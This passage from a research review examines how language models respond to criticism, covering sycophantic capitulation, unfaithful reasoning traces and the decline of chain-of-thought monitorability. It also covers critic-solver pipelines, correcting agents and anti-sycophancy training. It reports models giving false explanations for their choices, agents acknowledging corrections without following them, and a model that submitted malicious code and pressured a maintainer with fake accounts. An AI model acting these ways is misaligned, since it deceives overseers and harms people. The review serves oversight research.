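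On some tasks, reasoning often gave way to the user's claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning did so 95.7% of the time when the claim came in a follow-up to a yes-or-no question about a pathology image, compared with 76.4% when it came with the question. The judges looked for the earliest sign of giving way in each affected trace. On clock faces, it was usually a description of the picture that differed from the model's earlier, correct reading. On pathology images, it was sometimes a changed description and sometimes open deference to the user. The judges agreed less about where the first sign appeared than about whether the reasoning had given way, so the researchers treat the locations as exploratory.

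Rationalisation is particularly hard to detect when the model changes its description of a picture to fit the user's belief. Each step in the trace, from that description to the answer, may follow from the one before, so a reader without the picture can't tell that the description was changed.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish unfaithful traces from biased ones. An unfaithful trace gives a false account of how the model reached its answer, while a biased trace can accurately record reasoning directed at a preferred conclusion. The tonsil trace is a poor guide to the answer that followed it, but the clock trace may accurately show how the model arrived at the wrong time. Comparing the trace with the answer can reveal the problem in the tonsil case, but finding the problem in the clock case requires comparing the trace with the picture.

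Islam and colleagues also tested whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answers. They took cases where a model had given way under all five kinds of pressure they used, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and left the picture and the user's claim in place. The model then wrote only the final answer. On maths figures, this corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 returned to the right answer almost every time, and GPT-5.4 Mini did so about half the time.

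On pathology images, the same replacement restored only 31.4% of the answers. In more than two thirds of those cases, the models still sided with the user despite having a correct line of reasoning, apparently their own, in their context. The experiment therefore created many trace-answer mismatches by design. The result also fits the lower rate of mismatches that Li and colleagues found in school maths. A model depends on the steps it has written when an answer takes several steps to derive, but the user's claim can sway the answer despite the trace when the model can answer yes or no directly. The restored reasoning also never mentioned the user's claim, which may partly explain why it restored so few answers.

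### Asking the model what changed its mind

A user who can't see the trace might ask the model why it answered as it did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations by supplying the reason themselves. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 requests, one item nearly always appeared in the answer, as Einstein did among the scientists. The researchers then began the model's trace with a sentence giving a reason to leave that item out. One version gave a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and another gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. Finally, they asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

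| Model | Item kept, no insertion | Item kept, extreme reason | Item kept, plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models followed the inserted text far more readily than models follow insertions in maths problems. A list of great scientists can't be checked by calculation, and the text came at the very start of the trace, where misleading insertions also do the most damage in maths.

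When asked about the omission, the models usually gave a different reason, for example that they had aimed for a range of scientific fields. At least some of them had access to the real reason. In one of the few disclosures, the model described an instruction in its private "think" section and called it a critical error. So a model that doesn't disclose the reason hasn't necessarily lost the earlier trace.

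The disclosure rates probably understate how often models gave the true reason for an omission, because they appear to cover every list written after an insertion, including lists that still contained the item and so had no omission to explain. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures of the plausible reason came from lists that left the item out, its rate for those lists would be about 63% (35.3 / 56.4). The same adjustment barely changes the rates for extreme reasons, which stay below 20% for all three models.

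Hao and colleagues found that internal activity patterns associated with sycophancy and deception were strong while the models gave these false explanations. That doesn't show an intention to deceive, since a model may give a respectable reason simply because people usually do. Either way, the cause of the omission was in the trace but not in the model's later explanation, which matters to anyone trying to determine the effect of a critique.

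Models also described the text differently depending on where the researchers put it. The model attributed the omission to the user's request when the instruction to leave someone out came in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the instruction came inside the trace. Even if a model fully uses a correction that someone inserts into its trace, its account may therefore not show that anyone corrected it.

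### Agreement and dependence

A model can also mislead by overstating how much a critic influenced its answer. When a model gives the answer a user suggested, the user has a second independent source for it only if the model would have given that answer anyway. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested models' ability to report whether they would have given the same answer without the suggestion, which the paper calls self-attribution.

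They applied the first of the four tests above, removing the information and asking again. Let c be the number of times, out of four fresh attempts without a suggestion, that the model gives the suggested answer. If the model adopted the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, then

- the suggestion was influential if c is 0 or 1;
- it was not influential if c is 3 or 4;
- the case is too unclear to score if c is 2.

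A suggestion that the model did not adopt also counts as not influential. The researchers asked each model to end its reply with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". They scored these lines by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the user, never does so or guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so it scored only 0.53 and its statements carried almost no information about which suggestions had influenced it. GPT-5.5 scored highest, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

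The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning trace. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the trace but stayed at 0.50, or chance level, in the final answer, so someone reading only the answer would have learned nothing about the suggestion's effect. Training a model to acknowledge influence in its trace evidently doesn't automatically lead it to acknowledge that influence to the user.

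Training the final line directly worked much better. Zhou and colleagues kept each model's own reasoning and answer, replaced only the last line with what the removal test had shown, and trained the model on the result. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and four open models ended between 0.85 and 0.90. Shuffling the correct lines among the examples eliminated the benefit, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. The trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong in about one response in six, mostly because it failed to distinguish agreeing with a suggestion from depending on it. Training on user suggestions alone also made the model worse at attributing its answers to other sources, such as retrieved passages.

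The suggestions in this study came with the question, before the model had given an answer. The definition of influence would also have to change before it could be used for critiques. Suppose a critic wrongly claims that 24 × 7 is 148, and the solver rechecks the product and changes its answer from 398 to 408. The critique caused the correction, but under the current definition it had no influence because the solver didn't adopt the critic's number. A test for critiques would have to count any change that disappears when the critique is removed.

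### How much control models have over their traces

A trace would be poor evidence if a model could write anything there without affecting its answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their traces. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

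The paper behind the post, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of an instruction to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time. Models were much better at following instructions about their visible output.

These results make a staged trace less likely. A model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning would probably struggle to write a convincing account of weighing a critique while deciding on some other basis. OpenAI also found that models had less control over their traces when they reasoned for longer, so long traces may be harder to stage than short ones. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control only slightly.

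But a model with little control over its reasoning trace can still leave out an influence without trying to hide it, and its reasoning can be biased without any control over the trace. The tests were also indirect. They measured whether models follow instructions about their traces, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for models disguising their reasoning for their own purposes.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its traces on simple tasks and could solve problems with fewer written steps, although it still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase this control. In the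 March study, this training had reduced one small model's control more than tenfold, so the effect evidently varies. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces on request, but still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. It also reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with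 a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

The notebook sum is far below either limit, so a current model could check a critic's arithmetic without writing any of it down. A trace that contains no check therefore doesn't show that the model failed to make one.

### What a reader can infer

How much a trace reveals depends on what it contains besides agreement or disagreement.

| The trace after a critique | Reasonable inference | Useful next step |
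|---|---|---|
| Accepts the critique and reworks the disputed step, and the answer changes to match | The solver probably used the critique, though it may have copied the critic's answer | Send a wrong critique in the same tone |
| Accepts the critique in general terms | Very little | Compare the old and new answers |
| Ends on a different answer from the one the model gives | The answer is unreliable, and so is the trace | Resample the answer, or work it out independently |
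| Rejects the critique with a calculation or fact | The rejection is justified if the calculation or fact holds up | Check it directly |
| Rejects the critique with a reason that would fit any critique | The rejection is probably a rationalisation, but the answer may still be right | Ask for the disputed step alone |
| Doesn't mention the critique | The solver may have ignored it or used it without writing so | Remove the critique and ask again |

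The fourth row is the most useful for the user with the notebooks. If the trace shows that 24 × 7 is 168 because 20 × 7 is 140 and 4 × 7 is 28, the user can check the arithmetic without knowing what led the model to write it. Sound reasoning justifies an answer even if the model would have kept that answer without that reasoning.

How a model will respond to the next critique depends on what caused it to change its answer after this one. An overseer can't establish that cause by reading a single trace, even if the trace gives sound reasons and engages carefully with the objection. The overseer has to vary the critique and see whether the answers change with it. This is easiest on tasks that take several steps to derive, where the answer tends to follow the written reasoning, but it matters most on questions the model can answer in one step, because a trace can then be entirely correct and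 still have little effect on the answer.

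## Can overseers rely on criticism to change what a model does?

Someone who oversees a model usually wants more from a criticism than one better reply. A developer who tells a coding agent to stop leaving temporary files behind wants a clean folder today and in next week's task too. For that to happen, four links have to hold:

1. Someone detects the error.
2. The model's next answer or action changes.
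3. The change fixes the error.
4. The fix lasts into later steps and later tasks.

Each link can fail separately. In the notebook example, the critic may overlook the line "24 × 7 = 158". The solver may repeat 398 after the objection, or change its answer to 388, which is also wrong. Even if it corrects the total to 408, it may then price the next order of 7 notebooks at 158 dollars.

If each probability below is conditional on all the earlier links holding, then

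P(lasting fix) = P(detected) × P(changed) × P(fixed) × P(lasts)

Suppose the four values are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Then 30% of errors get a lasting fix. Raising detection from 0.8 to 1 would increase this to 38%, while raising the last value from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase it to 45%. Improving the critic is therefore not always the most effective change, though detection is harder when the critic is a weaker model than the solver. The formula also leaves out correct answers that the same criticism makes wrong, so an overseer has to count those separately.

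### A precise reviewer and an unresponsive solver

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured the first three links on 4,181 competition maths problems in ten tiers of difficulty. They compared two ways of organising several copies of gpt-oss-120b. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with a diagnosis and a suggested fix. In the group, three copies discuss a shared answer, which any of them can reject or revise, and they submit it only when all three approve.

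The group and the pipeline each had up to three attempts at each problem, with a hint after each failure. The group solved 89.2% of the problems, the pipeline solved 85.2%, and a single copy that also had three attempts solved 78.8%. Teamwork added little on the two easiest tiers, but on tiers 6 to 9 it added about 10 to 16 points in the pipeline and 14 to 20 in the group.

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer, meaning that a larger share of its objections concerned answers that really were wrong. But its answers changed far less often after those objections:

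| Measure | Share of what | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objection was right (precision) | All objections | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| The error drew an objection (recall) | Wrong answers under review | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| The next answer changed | Objections to wrong answers | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| The error was repaired | Wrong answers that drew an objection | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| The answer stayed right | Right answers that drew an objection | 92.1% | 70.8% |

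In the third row, 1,766 of 5,253 objections in the pipeline led to a different answer, as did 4,876 of 5,214 in the group. In one pipeline case, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one.

The 33.6% and 5.1% rates have different denominators, so dividing 5.1 by 33.6 doesn't show that 15% of the pipeline's changes fixed the error. The 33.6% counts single rounds of feedback, while the 5.1% compares the answer before review with the answer after the last round.

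Yang and colleagues call an objection useful if the answer it targeted was wrong, even if the objection itself contains an error, such as the claim that 24 × 7 is 148. The pipeline's solver may therefore sometimes have been right to ignore the advice. The count of changed answers also includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

The remaining rows can be combined because they share a set of reviews. Of every 100 objections in the pipeline, about 86 concerned wrong answers and led to 4 repairs, while 14 concerned right answers and made 1 of them wrong. Of every 100 in the group, 64 concerned wrong answers and led to 18 repairs, while 36 concerned right answers and made 10 of them wrong. The group had a larger net gain, 8 right answers compared with 3, but its losses offset more than half of its repairs.

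The gap in repairs also narrows if the count includes every wrong first answer, even those nobody objected to. The pipeline repaired 11.0% of these answers and left 48.8% unchanged, while the group repaired 25.7% and left 26.2% unchanged. Yang and colleagues describe the unchanged answers as neglect of criticism, but their formula includes errors that the reviewer missed, and the pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of the errors.

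### What else differed between the designs

In the pipeline, criticism arrives in a separate advice field, and the executor can read it without changing its answer. In the group, the objection appears in the shared conversation, and the answer can't go forward until everyone approves it. Some of the 93.5% therefore reflects the voting rule rather than how persuasive the models found the criticism.

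The group also had three judges instead of one, different prompts and memory, and more rounds of discussion. It used about 616,000 tokens per problem, about 50% more than the pipeline. Its first answers also seem to have been better. The published repair and loss rates imply that, in the attempts the researchers could classify, about 41% of the group's first answers were wrong, compared with 64% of the pipeline's. Review raised the share of right answers in those attempts by 6.7 percentage points in the group and 5.8 in the pipeline. That difference is small, so much of the group's lead probably came from something other than its response to objections.

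To look more directly at how criticism is delivered, the researchers changed the pipeline in two ways. One version forced the solver to begin its reply with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ..." The other placed the reviewer's guidance in the solver's main working context, next to the current answer.

| Version | Problems solved | Answer changed after an objection to a wrong answer | Flagged errors repaired |
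|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 17.5% | 3.2% |
| Guidance in working context | 86.3% | 22.7% | 4.4% |
| Group | 89.2% | 93.5% | 28.6% |

(The paper's appendix puts the middle two figures for changed answers at 20.0% and 24.7%, which leaves the order the same.)

When the solver had to write a sentence acknowledging the criticism, it left 79.2% of its wrong first answers unchanged, up from 48.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the solver could easily comply by writing the sentence and keeping its answer. They tried only one wording, so a different instruction might do better.

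Putting guidance in the working context raised accuracy by 1.1 points over the original pipeline and by 3.8 points over forced acknowledgement. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that solvers act on criticism more readily when it reaches them directly. That holds in the comparison with forced acknowledgement, but the solver changed its answer less often than in the original pipeline. The researchers attribute this to the new version solving some problems before they reached a formal objection, which left a harder set behind. This could be right, but then the extra accuracy isn't evidence that the solver acts on criticism more readily.

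Another version that let the pipeline revise for longer also reached 86.3%, but the share of right answers lost to mistaken objections rose from 8.3% to 18.3%. The extra rounds gave both good and bad criticism more chances to change an answer.

Designs that responded to criticism more often weren't always more accurate. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 835 problems with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the group changed its answer after 74.2% of objections to wrong answers, compared with 9.2% for the pipeline. But the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems and the group solved 58.7%, so an overseer who chose the more responsive design would have chosen the less accurate one.

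### Redirecting an agent partway through a task

Correcting an agent that clicks, types and edits files poses a further difficulty, because the actions it has already taken stay in place. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this with 165 web tasks, such as shopping, finding places on a map and managing code. They rewrote each task as an incomplete or mistaken request plus a later message that added, revised or withdrew a detail. The agent started on the first request and received the message 60% of the way through the actions it would otherwise have taken.

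The researchers also ran every task without the later message and marked both runs against what the user finally wanted. These are the results for messages that added a detail:

| Model | Tasks completed without the message | Tasks completed with it | Completed only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 |
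| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 |

(The totals combine the paper's counts of paired outcomes.)

The messages clearly worked, and they rarely caused a model to fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Of Opus 4.5's 91 successes, 70 depended on the message. When the message corrected a mistaken request, nearly all the successes depended on it, since most models almost never succeeded without it. Still, Opus 4.5, the best of these models, failed 74 of the 165 tasks in the table. The success rate doesn't distinguish agents that ignored the message from those that understood it but then got stuck on the website.

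Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, after which the success rate levelled off. The first few actions after a correction are therefore the most useful ones for an overseer to watch. In tasks that Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the message, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average with the message, so extra effort is a poor sign of progress.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, propose a measure that would separate responsiveness from success. They compare what the agent does after an intervention with a reference sequence of actions that reflects the change the user wanted:

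steerability = average similarity between the actual actions and the reference actions

An agent that follows the new instruction but fails at the last step would still score well on this measure, while one that carries on with its old plan would score badly. However, someone has to produce the reference sequence, and a task often has several good ones.

The later messages in the web tasks changed or completed a request. An agent can accept such a message without conceding a mistake, as with the updates to maths problems in the study of interrupted reasoning. The results therefore suggest what agents can do with new information, but probably overstate how readily agents would accept criticism of their own plans.

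### What happens when real users object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with AI agents. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting its work, rejecting it or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

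Objections are thus common in this work, but how often developers object doesn't show how well objections work. A developer may object often because the agent makes many mistakes, because the developer is attentive, or because the agent didn't fix the problem the first time. Only the third reason would mean that objections don't always work.

What happened to the code better shows how developers exercise control. About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. Developers left out or deleted about 30%, and agents rewrote about 8%, typically after an objection. Some of the deleted code may have been useful as an experiment, so not every deletion is a correction. But deleting code works regardless of how the agent responds to criticism.

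Users can object only to problems they notice. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, developers pushed back about as often as in other sessions, but the saved code contained 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 where developers and agents wrote the code together. The comparison shows that developers can object regularly while many errors go undetected. It doesn't prove that they overlooked these weaknesses, because the projects may differ in other ways and an automated scanner found the weaknesses. The developers were early adopters who chose to publish their logs, and they may supervise agents more closely than most people do.

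*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader group of users, drawing on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used an Anthropic tool that labels conversations and reports only grouped results. About half of the conversations contained friction, which the researchers define as anything that slows the user's progress, such as a vague request, a misunderstanding or a wrong answer.

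When users responded to friction by challenging the model's reasoning, 81.5% of conversations had a productive outcome, the highest rate of any strategy. Asking for simpler output came next at 80.3%, and the rate for correcting a factual error was 76.8%. Across all the ways users directly repaired a misunderstanding, the rate was 61.8%.

These figures look much better than the repair rates in maths, but they measure whether friction was productive, which Shao and colleagues define as leading to clarification, refinement or learning. A model judged this from the conversation, and nobody checked whether the final answers were right. If a user wrongly challenges a correct answer and the model politely accepts the challenge, the exchange could look like a successful refinement. If the model rightly keeps its answer and explains why, the exchange may also count as productive, although the answer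 didn't change.

The comparison between strategies has a similar problem, because users chose their own. Someone who challenges a particular step has usually understood the answer well enough to find a fault in it, so they might do well with any strategy. The labels also had limited testing. For each one, the researchers revised the instructions until the model's labels fully matched their own on the same ten conversations. The 81.5% is best read as a sign that challenging a model's reasoning usually moves the conversation forward.

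The same study gives some reason to worry that users will miss mistakes where they matter most. Users reworked the model's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, but in only 52% of those with the highest stakes, such as irreversible legal or financial decisions. In the highest-stakes conversations, they more often asked for explanations instead. Asking for an explanation can expose an error, but people also ask when they don't know enough to criticise.

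### Corrections that wear off

A later task starts without the user's earlier corrections unless some software carries them over. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested how well this works. They went through 32 very long coding sessions and found 142 cases where an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks on whether the agent followed a preference that the user had already expressed, for instance about cleaning up files. The new task didn't mention the preference. Six models then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

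| What the agent received besides the task | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory tool | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

With the memory tool, agents still violated 57.5% of the preferences. Failed retrieval explains only part of this, since agents with the relevant rule in context still violated 46%. Giving them only the relevant rules helped no more than giving them the whole list, so they weren't simply overlooking the rule among others.

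Zhou and colleagues found that agents sometimes acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then finished the task without following it. At other times they recognised the preference but treated it as less important than completing the task. The sample was small, at 29 checks, and the corrections concerned working style, so the rates may not apply to corrected facts or calculations.

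TellOnce is a system that turns a correction into a rule with a defined scope and, where possible, an automatic check. If the developer says to remove temporary files, the software can look for them before it lets the agent finish. When a check fails, the software blocks the action or prompts the agent to revise its work. If no reliable check is possible, the rule stays in the prompt as guidance.

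The researchers tested the system with simulated users who corrected agents during practice tasks and then stayed silent. On the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated the users' preferences 93.0% of the time with Mem0 and 39.2% with TellOnce. Claude Haiku 4.5 violated them 96.1% of the time with Mem0 and 68.8% with TellOnce. On travel planning, violations fell to between 12.6% and 14.5% for all three models. The agents did the tasks about as well as before. Checks evidently make corrections last longer, but on ClawArena corrected agents still often did what their users had asked them not to do.

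### Right answers that did not guide actions

A model can also answer a question correctly and then act against its own answer. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines the model's behaviour in simulated replays of the test.

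*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replays the model often reasoned, as it had in July, that the people it targeted were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. These resemble rationalisations, since they let the model carry on without good evidence that its targets weren't real. The conclusion happened to be correct in the replays, but in July the model had used the same kind of reasoning when it attacked a real person.

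A belief that the targets were simulated doesn't easily explain all the attacks, because Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its answer may differ from what it assumed during the task, much as GPT-5-mini could identify evidence against a conclusion and still keep the conclusion. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

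These findings cover only what the model said when asked, so they don't show how it would respond to a critique of its reasoning. If a critic explained why the argument about simulation was invalid, the model might stop or find another justification. Still, an overseer who had asked the model whether the attack would do harm could have received the right answer and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model would do next.

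### Which signs of uptake an overseer can check

The signs that a criticism has worked differ in how hard they are to check and in how much they rule out.

| Sign | How to check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model acknowledges the criticism | Read the reply | The answer may be the same as before |
| The answer or file changes | Compare it with the previous version | The change may miss the error or copy the critic's mistake |
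| The error is gone | Run a test or calculation that the model didn't write | The revision may have broken something else |
| The fix lasts | Set a later task where the same error would matter, with no reminder | The model may fail where the error takes a less familiar form |

A model's acknowledgement of a criticism is weak evidence that it acted on it, because models acknowledge criticism so readily. The solvers in Feedback Friction did so even when they repeated their errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a solver acknowledges 99% of the criticisms it acts on and 95% of those it doesn't. An acknowledgement then multiplies the odds that it acted by only 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.04. A missing acknowledgement is more informative because it multiplies the odds by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. Requiring the solver to acknowledge every criticism removes that signal, and in the pipeline it also lowered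 accuracy. A correct conclusion in the reasoning trace is stronger evidence, but the model may still give a different answer.

Comparing versions of an answer takes very little effort and would have exposed the pipeline's most common failure: 3,487 objections to wrong answers led to no change. Confirming that the error is gone takes more work. The overseer can independently test a calculation or a program, but the only way to check legal advice or a medical judgement may be to ask another expert, so the overseer may know that the answer changed without knowing whether it improved.

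Few overseers will test whether a fix lasts, because the evidence appears only later, in a different task. Testing is most worthwhile for corrections that apply repeatedly, such as a rule about files or a correction to a figure used in many calculations. For a mistake in a single email, the third sign is enough.

When the overseer controls the software, the most dependable method is to block the next step until the problem is fixed. The group's voting rule, TellOnce's checks and a developer's decision to leave code out all work this way. None of them requires the model to agree with the criticism, but they all depend on the critic being right. The group lost 29% of the right answers that someone objected to because it insisted on resolving every objection, so blocking rules are better suited to errors that a test can confirm than to matters of opinion.

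Blocking matters most for irreversible actions, because a later correction can't undo them even if the model fully accepts it. After the July incident, AISI strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its test systems on the principle that these safeguards must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

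## Can models be trained to accept good criticism and reject bad?

Unlike a single critique, training can change how a model responds to all later ones. The difficulty is deciding what to reward. Suppose a developer trains the notebook solver on two cases and gives it a point whenever it ends on the right total, 408:

| Training case | Solver never changes its answer | Solver always adopts the critic's total | Solver rechecks the sum |
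|---|---|---|---|
| Solver has 408, critic wrongly says 398 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solver has 398, critic rightly says 408 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the training data contain only correct answers that the critic wrongly disputes, a solver that ignores all criticism scores as well as one that rechecks its answers. If they contain only wrong answers that the critic corrects, a solver that copies the critic also scores as well as one that rechecks. Rechecking scores higher than both only when the data include both cases. The proportions matter too, because if the critic is wrong in nine of ten examples, a solver that never changes its answer still gets 90% of the points.

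### Training on one side or both

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared these options directly. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it, and the turns that followed from it, contained many right answers. Pairs of better and worse replies became the training data. Some pairs favoured keeping a right answer and others favoured accepting a correction. The test used new dialogues, half of each kind:

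| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Keeping only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Accepting only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Keeping only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
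| Llama 3.1 70B | Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training Mistral only on keeping its answers raised its score for doing so by 39 points but lowered its score for accepting corrections by 43. The same training didn't make Llama 70B firmer, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Training on both kinds of example gave each model its best overall score, although Mistral still lost 6 points on accepting corrections.

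The balanced training also helped against misleading arguments. When an adversary argued for false claims over several rounds, Llama 70B adopted 22.7% of them, down from 60.8% before training. The improvement partly carried over from trivia to common-sense questions, which the model answered together with a smaller one. Before training, the pair's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 73.2% if the larger model answered first. After training, the order made almost no difference.

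To find out how a trained model decides, the researchers tried to predict when Llama 3.1 8B would switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict 96% of its decisions. Including how confident each side sounded didn't significantly improve the predictions. The model had apparently learned to choose the more plausible answer, which is an improvement in judgement. But the analysis didn't measure the quality of the arguments, so it can't show whether a good argument could persuade the model to accept an answer it found implausible.

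### What firmness costs

Ma and colleagues tested methods for suppressing sycophancy by measuring capitulation and repair rates separately. To apply pressure, they named a wrong answer and asked the model "Are you sure?" To offer evidence, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer, such as a Wikipedia extract or a worked solution. When they presented the same note as the user's own opinion, the repair rate fell by 7 to 15 points.

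They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and maths. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and repaired 60.7% of its wrong ones with evidence. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 17.1% and 53.7%. The researchers then tried three methods:

- Preference training (DPO) shows the model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
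- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the preferred replies.
- Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights.

These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B after preference training, in percentage points:

| Task | Capitulation, trained on pressure only | Repair, trained on pressure only | Capitulation, trained on both | Repair, trained on both |
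|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, firmness training prevented far more repairs than capitulations, but on obscure facts both rates improved. The trade-off is common but not inevitable. Across all the models and tasks, preference training on pressure alone reduced capitulation in 12 of 16 combinations, and in 9 of those 12 it lowered at least one of the two repair rates. The corresponding count for supervised fine-tuning was 9 of 13. These counts treat a fall of 3 points the same as a fall of 50. Training on both kinds of message still produced both gains and losses in 7 of 16 combinations with preference training and 6 of 16 with fine-tuning. Qwen3 8B, which had rarely capitulated before, did so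 more often on all four tasks after preference training against pressure.

Ma and colleagues trace the trade-off to mechanisms that capitulation and repair share inside the models. They listed the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour. The two lists overlapped by 38% to 90%, depending on the model and task, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The steering patterns for the two behaviours were also similar, so adding or subtracting either pattern tended to affect both behaviours.

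The researchers tried removing from each pattern the part it shared with the other. On the misconception questions, the number of settings that raised both repair rates without raising capitulation went from 5 to 10 out of 36. However, the test set had only 120 questions, so a 1.5-point gain for Llama 3.1 amounts to one extra repair. Ma and colleagues call this exploration preliminary. They mainly propose that developers aim for selectivity, judging any treatment for sycophancy by how much useful updating it preserves as well as how much capitulation it prevents.

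Their test has a gap, because the reference notes always supported the right answer and the pressure messages never did. A solver could get a perfect score by trusting anything labelled as a reference note. Learning to do that would be dangerous, given how readily models follow a wrong answer from a "verified source".

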